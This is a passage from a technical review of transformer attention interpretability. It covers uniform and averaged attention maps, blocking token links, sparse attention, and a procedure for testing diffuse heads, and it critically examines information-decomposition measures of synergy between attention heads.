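| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
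| SST (film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three datasets, learned attention made almost no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets. When learned attention matters so little, finding alternative weights that leave a prediction unchanged provides little evidence about attention in general.

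They then used the learned weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. For diabetes, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently but make the same predictions. The learned weights therefore captured something about which words matter. For anaemia, however, the alternative weights were just as useful, scoring 0.932 compared with 0.931 for the learned ones.

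*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay et al., 2019) extended the uniform test to translation and to tasks with two input texts. It compared models trained with uniform attention weights from the start with models given uniform weights only after training. Scores are percent accuracy, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

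| Task | Learned weights | Uniform from the start | Uniform after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

For film reviews, a model trained with uniform attention weights from the start did almost as well as the original, so most of the damage from making the weights uniform after training came from the sudden change. Much of the loss in translation also came from the sudden change.

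The collapse on SNLI happened simply because, in these models, the second sentence could affect the prediction only through the attention weights on the first. Uniform weights removed all information about the second sentence, so accuracy fell to 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three answers would give. We can therefore learn little from this result about how precise the weights need to be.

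Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights in transformers, including BERT, and found substantial losses on all three kinds of task. The losses make sense because attention is the only way transformers move information between tokens. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) gave BERT uniform attention in one layer at a time and measured how well that layer's vectors predicted brain activity. Predictions got worse for most deep layers but improved for shallow layers with contexts of up to 25 words. The intervention also replaced the value matrices, so the change in attention weights may not explain the whole effect.

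Later work narrowed the original claim. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that models could be trained to produce similar outputs with very different attention for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the debate helped shift research from looking at attention maps to intervening on attention heads.

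### Replacing every map with its average

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested whether the attention of pretrained transformers has to depend on the input. For each head $h$, they averaged the attention maps over a set $D$ of texts, entry by entry:

$$C^{(h)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{e \in D} A^{(h)}(e)$$

The texts came from each task's training set, without the labels. To make positions comparable, the researchers always put the separator token at the end of the input, and also in the middle if the input had two texts. They then replaced the original attention maps with these constant maps, left the model's other parameters unchanged and trained a small classifier on its token vectors. Tokens in such a model still exchange information, but in the same proportions for every text.

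The researchers tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a base version with 144 heads and a large version with 384. The six English tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), recognising paraphrases (MRPC), classifying film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding names, and labelling parts of speech.

Replacing every attention map with a constant one lowered performance by 8 percent on average. Replacing half of them caused no major loss in almost all cases and sometimes improved performance. To choose that half, the researchers had each head learn a mixture of its own map and the constant one, then replaced the maps of the heads that relied least on their own. Replacing the maps of the heads that relied most on their own gave the worst results of all the selection methods they tried.

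Models that were originally stronger lost a larger share of their performance when all maps became constant. DeBERTa was generally the strongest of the three and BERT the weakest. Hassid and colleagues suggest that better models make more use of input-dependent attention. This remains a hypothesis because the study covered only six models, but it is a reason not to assume that the 8 percent figure applies to today's much stronger models.

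The average also hides large differences between tasks. The table shows results for RoBERTa-base, including a version with all attention maps set to zero. The last column, calculated from these rounded scores, gives the share of attention's total benefit that the average maps preserve.

| Task | Original maps | Average maps | No attention | Benefit preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
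| Paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Sentence inference | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

For sentence inference, the score falls by only 12 percent, but three quarters of what attention contributed is gone. Comparing two sentences evidently needs weights that respond to them, while fixed patterns are nearly enough to label names. (Hassid and colleagues write that no loss exceeded 20 percent. RoBERTa-base loses a third of its grammaticality score, so they may mean percentage points.)

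Average maps are also far from uniform. In about 90 percent, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40 percent put most of the weight on special tokens. A fixed map that favoured nearby tokens did worse than the average maps on every task, scoring 0.77 on names and 0.08 on grammaticality. Maps averaged over the sentence-inference texts worked about as well on the other tasks as maps averaged over those tasks' own texts. Much of what these heads do therefore seems to follow stable patterns that don't depend on the subject matter.

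Losses were larger when the models had to fill in missing words, the task they had originally trained on. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation, because ELECTRA, which trained on a different task, lost less. But ELECTRA was also much worse at filling in words to begin with, so its performance had less room to fall.

### Blocking links between tokens

Blocking individual links between tokens can show which tokens mattered, which replacing a whole attention map can't do. *Map the Flow* (2025) credits this method to Geva and colleagues (2023). *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applied it to factual statements in GPT-2 and in Mamba, a design without standard attention. Blocking the flow of information from the subject of the statement to the last token in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in all the models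 tested.

Blocking any attention link disturbs the model, so the effect of blocking a particular link needs to be compared with a control. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) studied heads that seem to connect a cultural item with the identity associated with it. The main test blocks the links between the two. One control blocks links to an identity that isn't associated with the item, and another blocks the same links as the main test, but in an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

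Information can also travel around a blocked link. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be in a model that answers questions about pictures. The prompt names a shape, and the model answers with a letter after a colon.

| What the researchers blocked | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The colon reading the shape | 99.7% |
| The tokens in between reading the shape | 90.6% |
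| All later tokens reading the shape | 25.3% |
| 32 selected heads at the colon reading the picture | 88.2% |
| The tokens in between reading the picture | 96.4% |
| Both of these routes to the picture | 2.6% |

Removing either route to the picture alone has little effect, but removing both nearly always changes the model's answer, which testing only single links would not have shown.

Information can also bypass a blocked layer. *VLA-Trace* (2026) therefore blocks links in several neighbouring layers at once. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) does the same with windows of four layers, and blocks other kinds of link in the same layers as a control. A token's content may also have reached later tokens before the block takes effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates the effect of removing one reasoning step by setting the attention to that step to zero, and acknowledges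 that this ignores how the step has already changed the keys and values of later steps.

Blocking attention between parts of an input shows whether that connection is necessary, and swapping in internal vectors from another input can show whether they are enough to change the answer. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) did both with multiple-choice questions. When a passage came before the answer options, blocking attention from the options to the passage reduced accuracy by 26.8 percent on average. When the options came first, the causal mask already blocked this attention, and replacing the options' vectors with those from the passage-first order improved accuracy by 6.0 percent. Researchers can also swap attention maps. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of a new ability by copying attention maps from a later version of a model into an earlier one.

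### Making attention sparse

Another approach is to remove most of the links and train the model to manage without them. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave every link in a trained model a gate that is either open or closed:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij}=1) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

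Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its links and OLMo-7B, an open language model, kept 0.44 percent. Perplexity rose by only about 2 and 4 percent respectively. For texts of 64 tokens, 0.22 percent is no more than about nine links per head, so most rows in GPT-2 are empty and produce no output.

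The remaining connections were easier to interpret. In a copying task, 61 heads explained 90 percent of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter, while the sparse model took 9. On other tasks, explaining the sparse models' behavior took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

Draye and colleagues infer that much of a transformer's attention computation is redundant. They are right that a model retrained to use sparse attention can do without most links, but the original model may still have used them, because retraining let the sparse model reorganise its computation. In their small experiment with two-digit addition, an ordinary model spread information about each digit across all positions, while a sparse model attended to the digits it had to add, and to the carry only when it needed one. Both gave correct sums, so the ordinary model's diffuse attention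 was part of a working computation.

Removing links without retraining harms performance much more on some tasks than on others. *Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers Through Controlled Attention Perturbation*, presented at ICLR 2026, applied the same 75 percent sparsity to three kinds of vision model. Performance worsened by 2 percent for matching images with captions using CLIP, 7 percent for classifying images and 274 percent for generating images with diffusion.

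The percentages aren't directly comparable. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the last figure must come from a measure that rises as images get worse. The difference is still large, and the paper suggests that errors build up over the 250 steps a diffusion model takes to turn noise into an image. As a rough illustration, an error that grew by 0.53 percent per step would increase by about 274 percent over 250 steps. The type of link also mattered, as keeping only local links worked 7.6 times better than keeping only random ones.

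### Tracing why a head attends where it does

These interventions can show that a pattern matters without explaining what produces it. Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting each token's vector into features, which are directions that stand for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". If $z_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at token $i$ and $f_a$ is its direction, the attention score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

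$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{a,b} z_a(i)\, z_b(j)\; f_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K f_b$$

The largest terms show which combinations contributed most to the head's attention. A second calculation estimates how much of one feature's influence on another passes through each head, which links the cause of the attention to its effect.

In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where selected heads used it to compute their scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This confirmed that the match between features had caused the model to repeat "Sally".

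In principle, the method could show whether a flat row comes from equally good matches or equally poor ones, which look the same after softmax. The published examples concern heads that favour particular tokens, so it is unclear how well the method would work for diffuse heads. It also explains each score separately, although attention weights depend on how the scores compare. It doesn't yet find the important inhibitory effects automatically.

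### When a test misleads

A large effect doesn't prove that a pattern was doing what it appeared to do, because the replacement may give later layers inputs unlike any in their training. The film-review results illustrate this problem, and the same doubt applies to removing the start marker from Gemma 7B. It helps to compare the loss with that from an equally large change elsewhere. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled up to 800 selected heads and compared the effect with that of disabling as many random ones. Experiments that remove highly synergistic heads, which the next section covers, need such a comparison too.

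Finding no effect can also be misleading, because other heads may compensate for the disabled ones. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to the positions that the disabled heads no longer attend to.

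An intervention may also have no effect because it is too weak, even when attention matters. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) therefore verified that 16 to 24 percent of the attention had moved before checking whether the model's behaviour changed.

Finally, one task or dataset may not reveal what a head does. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could classify the training strings correctly either by checking whether the brackets were properly nested or by only counting whether there were as many opening as closing ones. Models with heads whose attention tracked nesting errors usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. Yet removing some of these heads made models follow that rule more.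 The effect of removing a head on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with the effect on new ones. An attention pattern can therefore help predict what a model will do without causing it.

### A procedure for one diffuse head

Suppose a head spreads its attention widely and one wants to know whether it does useful work. The tests need several tasks, texts with matching positions, and comparison heads from the same layer. They can then proceed in this order:

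1. **Remove the head** by replacing its output with the average. If performance falls more than it does for the comparison heads, the model uses the head. If nothing changes, freeze the other heads' attention maps and try again. An effect that appears only now means that other heads had compensated. If there is still none, the head is probably unimportant for these tasks, though it may matter for others.
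2. **Flatten the weights**, keeping any sink's share constant. If performance stays the same, the head does not need to select tokens, but it may still compute a useful average, for example to count something. Its value vectors would show what it averages. If performance falls, small differences between the weights matter even though the map looks flat.
3. **Use the average map.** If this restores the performance lost in step 2, the head relies on fixed preferences, such as for nearby tokens. If the loss remains, the weights probably have to respond to the text.
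4. **Swap in the map from another text** that has a different correct answer. If the model's answer shifts towards that other answer, the weights carry information that helps determine it. If performance merely gets worse, the new map may simply be unsuitable for the text.
5. **Block links**, first one at a time and then in groups with equal total weight. A single influential link means that the head is more selective than it looks. If only large groups matter, the information is widely spread or present in several places. If blocking two groups together does far more damage than the separate effects would suggest, either group may be able to replace the other.
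6. **Trace the scores** behind the links that mattered, then weaken the features that seem responsible. If the attention and the answer both change as predicted, there is good evidence for why the head attends there and how the model uses the result. If only the attention changes, other heads may be compensating, or the explanation may have identified a pattern that the answer does not depend on.

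## Measuring integration between heads with synergy

Interventions can show that a model relies on an attention pattern, but they don't measure how much information depends on several sources jointly. Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, tries to measure this. It separates synergy, the information that two sources provide only together, from what each provides alone. Researchers have applied it to pairs of attention heads and found the most synergy in the middle layers of language models. However, their synergy measure can also give high scores to simple averages and to unrelated heads.

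### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from learning $X$. Williams and Beer (2010) split the information that two sources have about a target into four parts. Either source can supply the redundant information, each source may have unique information that the other lacks, and synergistic information requires both:

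$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$$

The exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, is an example of pure synergy. If both bits are fair coin flips, either bit alone provides no information about the result, while both together provide 1 bit. Redundant and unique information must therefore be 0, and the whole bit is synergy. The three-bit parities in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment extend this problem to three sources.

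In most other cases, these three equations are not enough to determine four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts separately. A common choice, according to Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, is the minimum-mutual-information measure. It sets redundancy equal to the information from the less informative source:

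$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}, \qquad \text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \max\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

The second formula follows from the first. Synergy is then whatever the less informative source adds to the more informative one.

### Equal weights can produce synergy

The sum of two independent fair bits is 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each, and 1 with probability 1/2. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, and the two source bits together provide all of it. Once one bit is known, the sum still depends on the other, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so each bit alone provides 0.5 bits. The minimum-mutual-information measure therefore assigns 0.5 bits to redundancy, nothing to unique information and 1 bit to synergy.

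A head that gives equal weight to two tokens with values of 0 or 1 outputs half this sum, which carries the same information as the sum. Uniform attention can therefore produce synergy between tokens. The table compares this head with exclusive-or and two other ways of weighting the tokens. The last column assumes that independent bits have no redundant information.

| Output | Information from each bit alone | Information from both bits | Synergy, minimum-mutual-information measure | Synergy, no redundancy |
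|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All weight on the first bit | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum-mutual-information measure gives the first three outputs the same synergy, although only exclusive-or makes the effect of one bit depend on the other. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the output is 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. Each value identifies both bits, so the output is equivalent to a list of the two inputs, but the measure still assigns it 1 bit of synergy. Williams and Beer's original measure gives the same synergy values as this measure in all four cases.

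Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the minimum-mutual-information measure can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources, and describe it as an upper bound on redundancy. The equations imply that it is also an upper bound on synergy, since

$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \text{Red}$$

and any excess in redundancy raises synergy by the same amount.

### From tokens to heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, look for synergy between attention heads, not between tokens. They reduce each head to one number per generated token, the length of its averaged value vector before the output matrix:

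$$a_h(t) = \Big\lVert \sum_{j \le t} A^{(h)}_{tj}\, v^{(h)}_j \Big\rVert$$

They recorded these lengths while models wrote 100-token answers to 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue between friends. For every pair of heads, they then asked how much the two lengths at one token reveal about the two lengths at the next:

$$I\big(a_1(t),\, a_2(t);\; a_1(t+1),\, a_2(t+1)\big)$$

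This quantity has two targets, so ordinary partial information decomposition is not enough. Integrated information decomposition, developed by Mediano and colleagues, extends it to changes over time. Information at one token can be redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second or synergistic, and it can take any of these four forms at the next token, which makes 16 parts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of them, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy. They average each over all pairs that include a given head, rank the heads on both and subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

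These ranks depend on how the length of a head's output changes from token to token and how those changes relate to other heads. They do not show whether a given attention map is uniform, since a head with uniform weights could rank anywhere. The length also rises and falls as a head switches between active and dormant, so the ranks may partly reflect when heads switch on.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

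In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The researchers found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they compared experts instead of heads. Experts are feed-forward networks that the model chooses between for each token. The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core and liken the pattern to one in the human brain, where Luppi and colleagues (2022) had found more synergy in regions associated with complex thought than in sensory and motor regions.

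The layer profiles show which layers in each model have the most synergy, but not how much they have. The researchers rescaled each model's layer averages so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, however small the difference between them.

To check whether the pattern comes from the architecture alone, the researchers followed Pythia-1B through training. The profile looked random at the earliest checkpoints, then a peak gradually appeared in the middle layers and stabilised. This is good evidence that training produces the pattern in this model, but they did not repeat the test in the other model families.

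They also built graphs whose nodes are heads, not tokens as in the section on connectivity, and weighted each link by the pair's synergy or redundancy. As in the brain data, the synergy graphs had higher global efficiency and the redundancy graphs had higher modularity. The redundancy graphs' high modularity is unsurprising if redundancy mainly reflects similar activity, because heads that resemble the same head tend to resemble one another and form groups.

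### Unrelated heads can look synergistic

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two parts of the decomposition and gives the full formula. The first step is to calculate the information that passes between each combination of sources and targets, taking the lowest value wherever the information has to be available from either head alone. Adding and subtracting these values then gives the 16 parts.

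A simple case shows what the synergy score responds to. Suppose two heads are completely unrelated. The length of each head's output provides $a$ bits about its own next length and none about the other head's. The formula starts from these values:

| Information from … to … | Either head alone | Head 1 | Head 2 | Both heads together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | $a$ |
| Head 1 | 0 | $a$ | 0 | $a$ |
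| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | $a$ | $a$ |
| Both heads together | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $2a$ |

To get the synergy that remains synergy, one adds the four corner cells and the four central cells and subtracts the other eight. The result is $4a + 2a - 4a = 2a$, which equals all the information that the pair carries from one token to the next. The redundancy that remains redundancy is the top-left cell, 0. So two heads that never affect each other get the highest synergy possible for their total information. (Some of the other 14 parts are negative and cancel out.)

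If the two heads instead have identical outputs, every cell contains $a$, so synergy is 0 and redundancy is $a$. A ranking from redundant to synergistic could therefore largely be a ranking from similar to dissimilar heads. The results would then suggest that training makes middle-layer heads more different from one another, which is plausible but much weaker evidence of integration.

Real heads all respond to the same text, so few pairs are completely unrelated. One could measure the problem by pairing a head's activity on one prompt with another head's activity on a different prompt. No integration can occur between these recordings, so any synergy that remains comes from the method.

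It is also uncertain which redundancy measure Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used. Their methods section gives Williams and Beer's original measure, but Riedl and Rosas write that the study used minimum mutual information. Rosas co-wrote both papers.

### Removing and training synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether the models depend on synergistic heads. They disabled heads from most to least synergistic and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed on the same text. In all four models, this changed the predictions more than disabling heads in random order. In a second test, they added random noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Noise in the most synergistic heads reduced accuracy the most, and noise in the most redundant heads reduced it the least. The paper presents both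 results as graphs, without exact figures.

The random heads came from the whole model, while the synergistic ones were concentrated in the middle layers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth. The test of high-entropy heads in *Sparse Growing Transformer* has the same problem.

Early heads are not always dispensable. In that test, Qwen3-0.6B lost most of its mathematical ability without four heads from its first two layers. The models and methods of disruption differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the effect depends heavily on which early heads one disrupts.

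The training experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers updated only half of the model's heads, choosing the most synergistic, the most redundant or a random half. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from a reward, training the synergistic half gave the best MATH accuracy. Over five runs per group, the advantage was about 1.4 standard deviations over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. (The measure is Hedges' $g$, a version of Cohen's $d$ for small samples.)

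These effects are large, but they are measured in standard deviations across repeated runs, so they can correspond to small gains in accuracy. If the runs varied about equally in all three groups, random heads outperformed redundant heads by more than synergistic heads outperformed random ones, and much of the contrast would come from redundant heads being poor candidates for training. The researchers also kept the best of six checkpoints for each run, which favours any group whose scores fluctuate more.

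The researchers interpret the difference between the two training methods as a sign that synergy supports generalisation, because other work has found that reinforcement learning generalises better while supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation. But the two experiments also used different training data, and neither separated memorised from generalised answers. The researchers acknowledge other limits, such as that the length of a vector does not capture its direction and that the analysis of heads leaves out the feed-forward networks.

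### Composition and preservation scores

Zhang and colleagues call the two parts of the decomposition a composition score and a preservation score. They also represent each head by the length of its output, so their study repeats the method and doesn't test it independently. They standardise each head's activity so that its scale doesn't matter, then subtract the scores directly instead of subtracting ranks.

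Zhang and colleagues recorded five models, three from the Qwen3 family plus Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B-IT, as they answered ten school mathematics questions from GSM8K. Composition was again concentrated away from the first and last layers. It lay between the early and middle layers in Qwen3-4B and covered a broader range in Qwen3-14B. When the researchers measured only the feed-forward networks, composition increased gradually towards the later middle layers. They treat all these profiles as support for a middle stage of computation, but this prediction is weak because it allows the stage to lie almost anywhere except the two ends.

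Their evidence that middle layers represent abstract rules does not depend on synergy. They gave the models word sequences that followed patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common, so that "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same rule. They trained a simple classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the rule from what a layer added to the token vectors, then tested it on the other. The classifier worked best in the middle layers, where the identity of the last visible word was also harder to recover. This suggests that the middle layers combine words into relations between them, but it doesn't show that the heads with the highest composition scores do this.

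To test the heads themselves, Zhang and colleagues removed them from Gemma3-12B-IT in different orders, leaving the first and last layers intact. Accuracy on GSM8K fell most when they removed the heads highest in composition first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the heads highest in preservation first. Excluding those layers makes the comparison fairer than one across the whole model, but the random heads still came from all the remaining layers, so depth could again explain part of the difference.

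### Redundancy among groups of three heads

Pairwise scores can miss interactions among three or more heads. For example, knowing two of three bits gives no information about the parity of all three. A full decomposition would include these interactions, but Riedl and Rosas note that it becomes intractable for six or more sources. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs even before larger groups are counted.

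Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, analysed groups of three heads within a layer and reached a different result. The paper treats heads as players in a game and asks what a group contributes beyond its smaller subgroups. In practice, the calculation uses ordinary entropies. Bouchaffra recorded which positions each head attended to most and treated the resulting sequence as a single symbol for each text. For three heads, the contribution is

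$$Δ_{123} = -(H_1+H_2+H_3) + (H_{12}+H_{13}+H_{23}) - H_{123}$$

where $H_{12}$ is the joint entropy of heads 1 and 2, and so on. A positive value means that synergy outweighs redundancy, and a negative value means the reverse. Every group tested in BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama had a negative value. For BERT and GPT-2, the analysis covered only the first layer.

The sample of 500 GSM8K texts was probably too small to support this conclusion. If a head never produces the same sequence twice, its measured entropy is $\ln 500 = 6.215$. The joint entropy of two such heads is also $\ln 500$, and so is their mutual information. In BERT, nearly all pairs had a mutual information of 6.215. Two heads that attended at random would get the same value if neither repeated a sequence, because either head's sequence would be enough to identify the text.

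In GPT-2, one head had a lower entropy, and its mutual information with the others was about 5.4. If the other two heads in a group never repeat a sequence, the formula gives the negative of this head's entropy, about −5.4. The published value for one such group is −5.403. The negative values therefore don't establish that the heads are redundant. Using fewer possible symbols or many more texts would give a fairer test.

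Bouchaffra also used the entropies to choose which heads to remove from GPT-2. A head's score is its own entropy plus half its mutual information with each other head. Removing the 20 percent of heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random heads. At 12 percent or less, random removal sometimes worked better. If the other heads never repeat a sequence, the score is a multiple of the head's own entropy, so the method would remove heads whose attention patterns recur across texts. One example is a head that always attends to the first token, and removing it may do little harm for reasons unrelated to redundancy between heads.

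### Small-world graphs of heads

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, connect heads by the similarity of their queries. They averaged each head's query vectors over the answer to each of 400 reasoning questions, compared all pairs of heads and linked the most similar 25 percent. They then measured whether the graph was a small world, which combines tightly connected groups with short paths between them:

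$$\text{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $C$ is the average clustering coefficient and $E$ is the global efficiency. The other two values come from random graphs in which each head has as many links as in the original graph, so an index of 1 means the original is no more small-world than a random graph.

The researchers compared the index with performance on DRE-Bench, a set of puzzles about hidden rules. They measured performance by the average loss per token of the correct answer, where lower is better. The table shows the results for the puzzles about spatial rules.

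| Model | Small-world index | Loss per answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 0.580 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.21 | 0.341 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.27 | 0.340 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.59 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.60 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.70 | 0.241 |

A higher index goes with better performance in every row, but larger models also perform better. Any measure that grows with model size would show the same pattern.

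Comparing seven training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B rules out size as an explanation, because they all have the same size. On the spatial puzzles, the index rose from 0.46 to 1.19 while the loss fell from 0.826 to 0.375. But many things change steadily during training, and the two measures did not change at the same time. Between steps 30,000 and 65,000, the index rose from 0.56 to 0.81, while the loss fell only from 0.701 to 0.641. By step 71,000, the loss had dropped to 0.403, while the index had risen only to 0.85. The index exceeded 1 only at the final checkpoint, so for most of training the graph was less small-world than a random graph.

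Huang and colleagues also measured the importance of heads in Llama-3.2-3B by how strongly a small change in a head's output affects the loss. Of the most important quarter, 89.3 percent had links concentrated in few groups, compared with 36.9 percent of the others. One might have expected the important heads to connect many groups if their role were to combine information from different parts of the model. However, a link here means only that two heads have similar queries, so it doesn't show whether information passes between them.

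The researchers also used these graph scores to decide how heavily to prune each part of a model. When they removed 70 percent of Qwen3-8B's weights with a method called Wanda, uniform pruning gave a perplexity of 71.1. Using the scores to vary the pruning across both layers and heads lowered it to 52.6. Varying it only across layers gave 58.3, but varying it only across heads gave 97.6, worse than uniform pruning. Most of the benefit therefore came from deciding which layers to protect.

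### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to use information decomposition whenever they describe an AI system as more than the sum of its parts. People use "synergy" and "emergence" for interactions between heads, for groups of AI agents that outperform a single agent, and for human-AI pairs that do better than either does alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that without a common definition, researchers can't compare such claims or even disagree about them properly. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This criterion is falsifiable and, they say, doesn't depend on how one scores performance.

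One of several objections they discuss is that simpler measures, such as mutual information, would be enough. They reply that mutual information mixes redundancy with synergy, and that their proposal can guide the interpretation of simpler tests even when nobody calculates the full decomposition. A similar objection is that one could use O-information instead, which gives a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy. They accept it as a useful summary but maintain that explaining what a claim of emergence means still requires distinguishing synergy from redundancy.

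Another objection is that heads, agents and human–AI teams are too different to share an explanation. Riedl and Rosas answer that this is an empirical question, which depends on whether predictions from one kind of system hold in another. They also concede that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which target to use, what time span to measure over or how to define redundancy. The results for heads depend a good deal on these choices.

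The criterion is also easy to meet. Riedl and Rosas state it as a necessary condition, but when they discuss human–AI teams, they treat any positive synergy as sufficient. By that standard, the sum of two coin flips is emergent, and so is the output of a uniform head that averages two tokens. Even if we assume no redundancy between the coins, their sum has 0.5 bits of synergy.

One of the tests they describe is stricter. It takes the information that a summary of the whole system, $V$, provides about its own future and subtracts what each of the $n$ parts provides separately:

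$$Ψ = I(V_t;\, V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};\, V_{t+1})$$

For the two unrelated heads, with both lengths together as the summary, this gives $2a - a - a = 0$, so unrelated heads do not count as synergistic. The test's weakness is that it subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it. In a model with hundreds of similar heads, the result could be far below zero even if some of them combine information in a way that none could alone.
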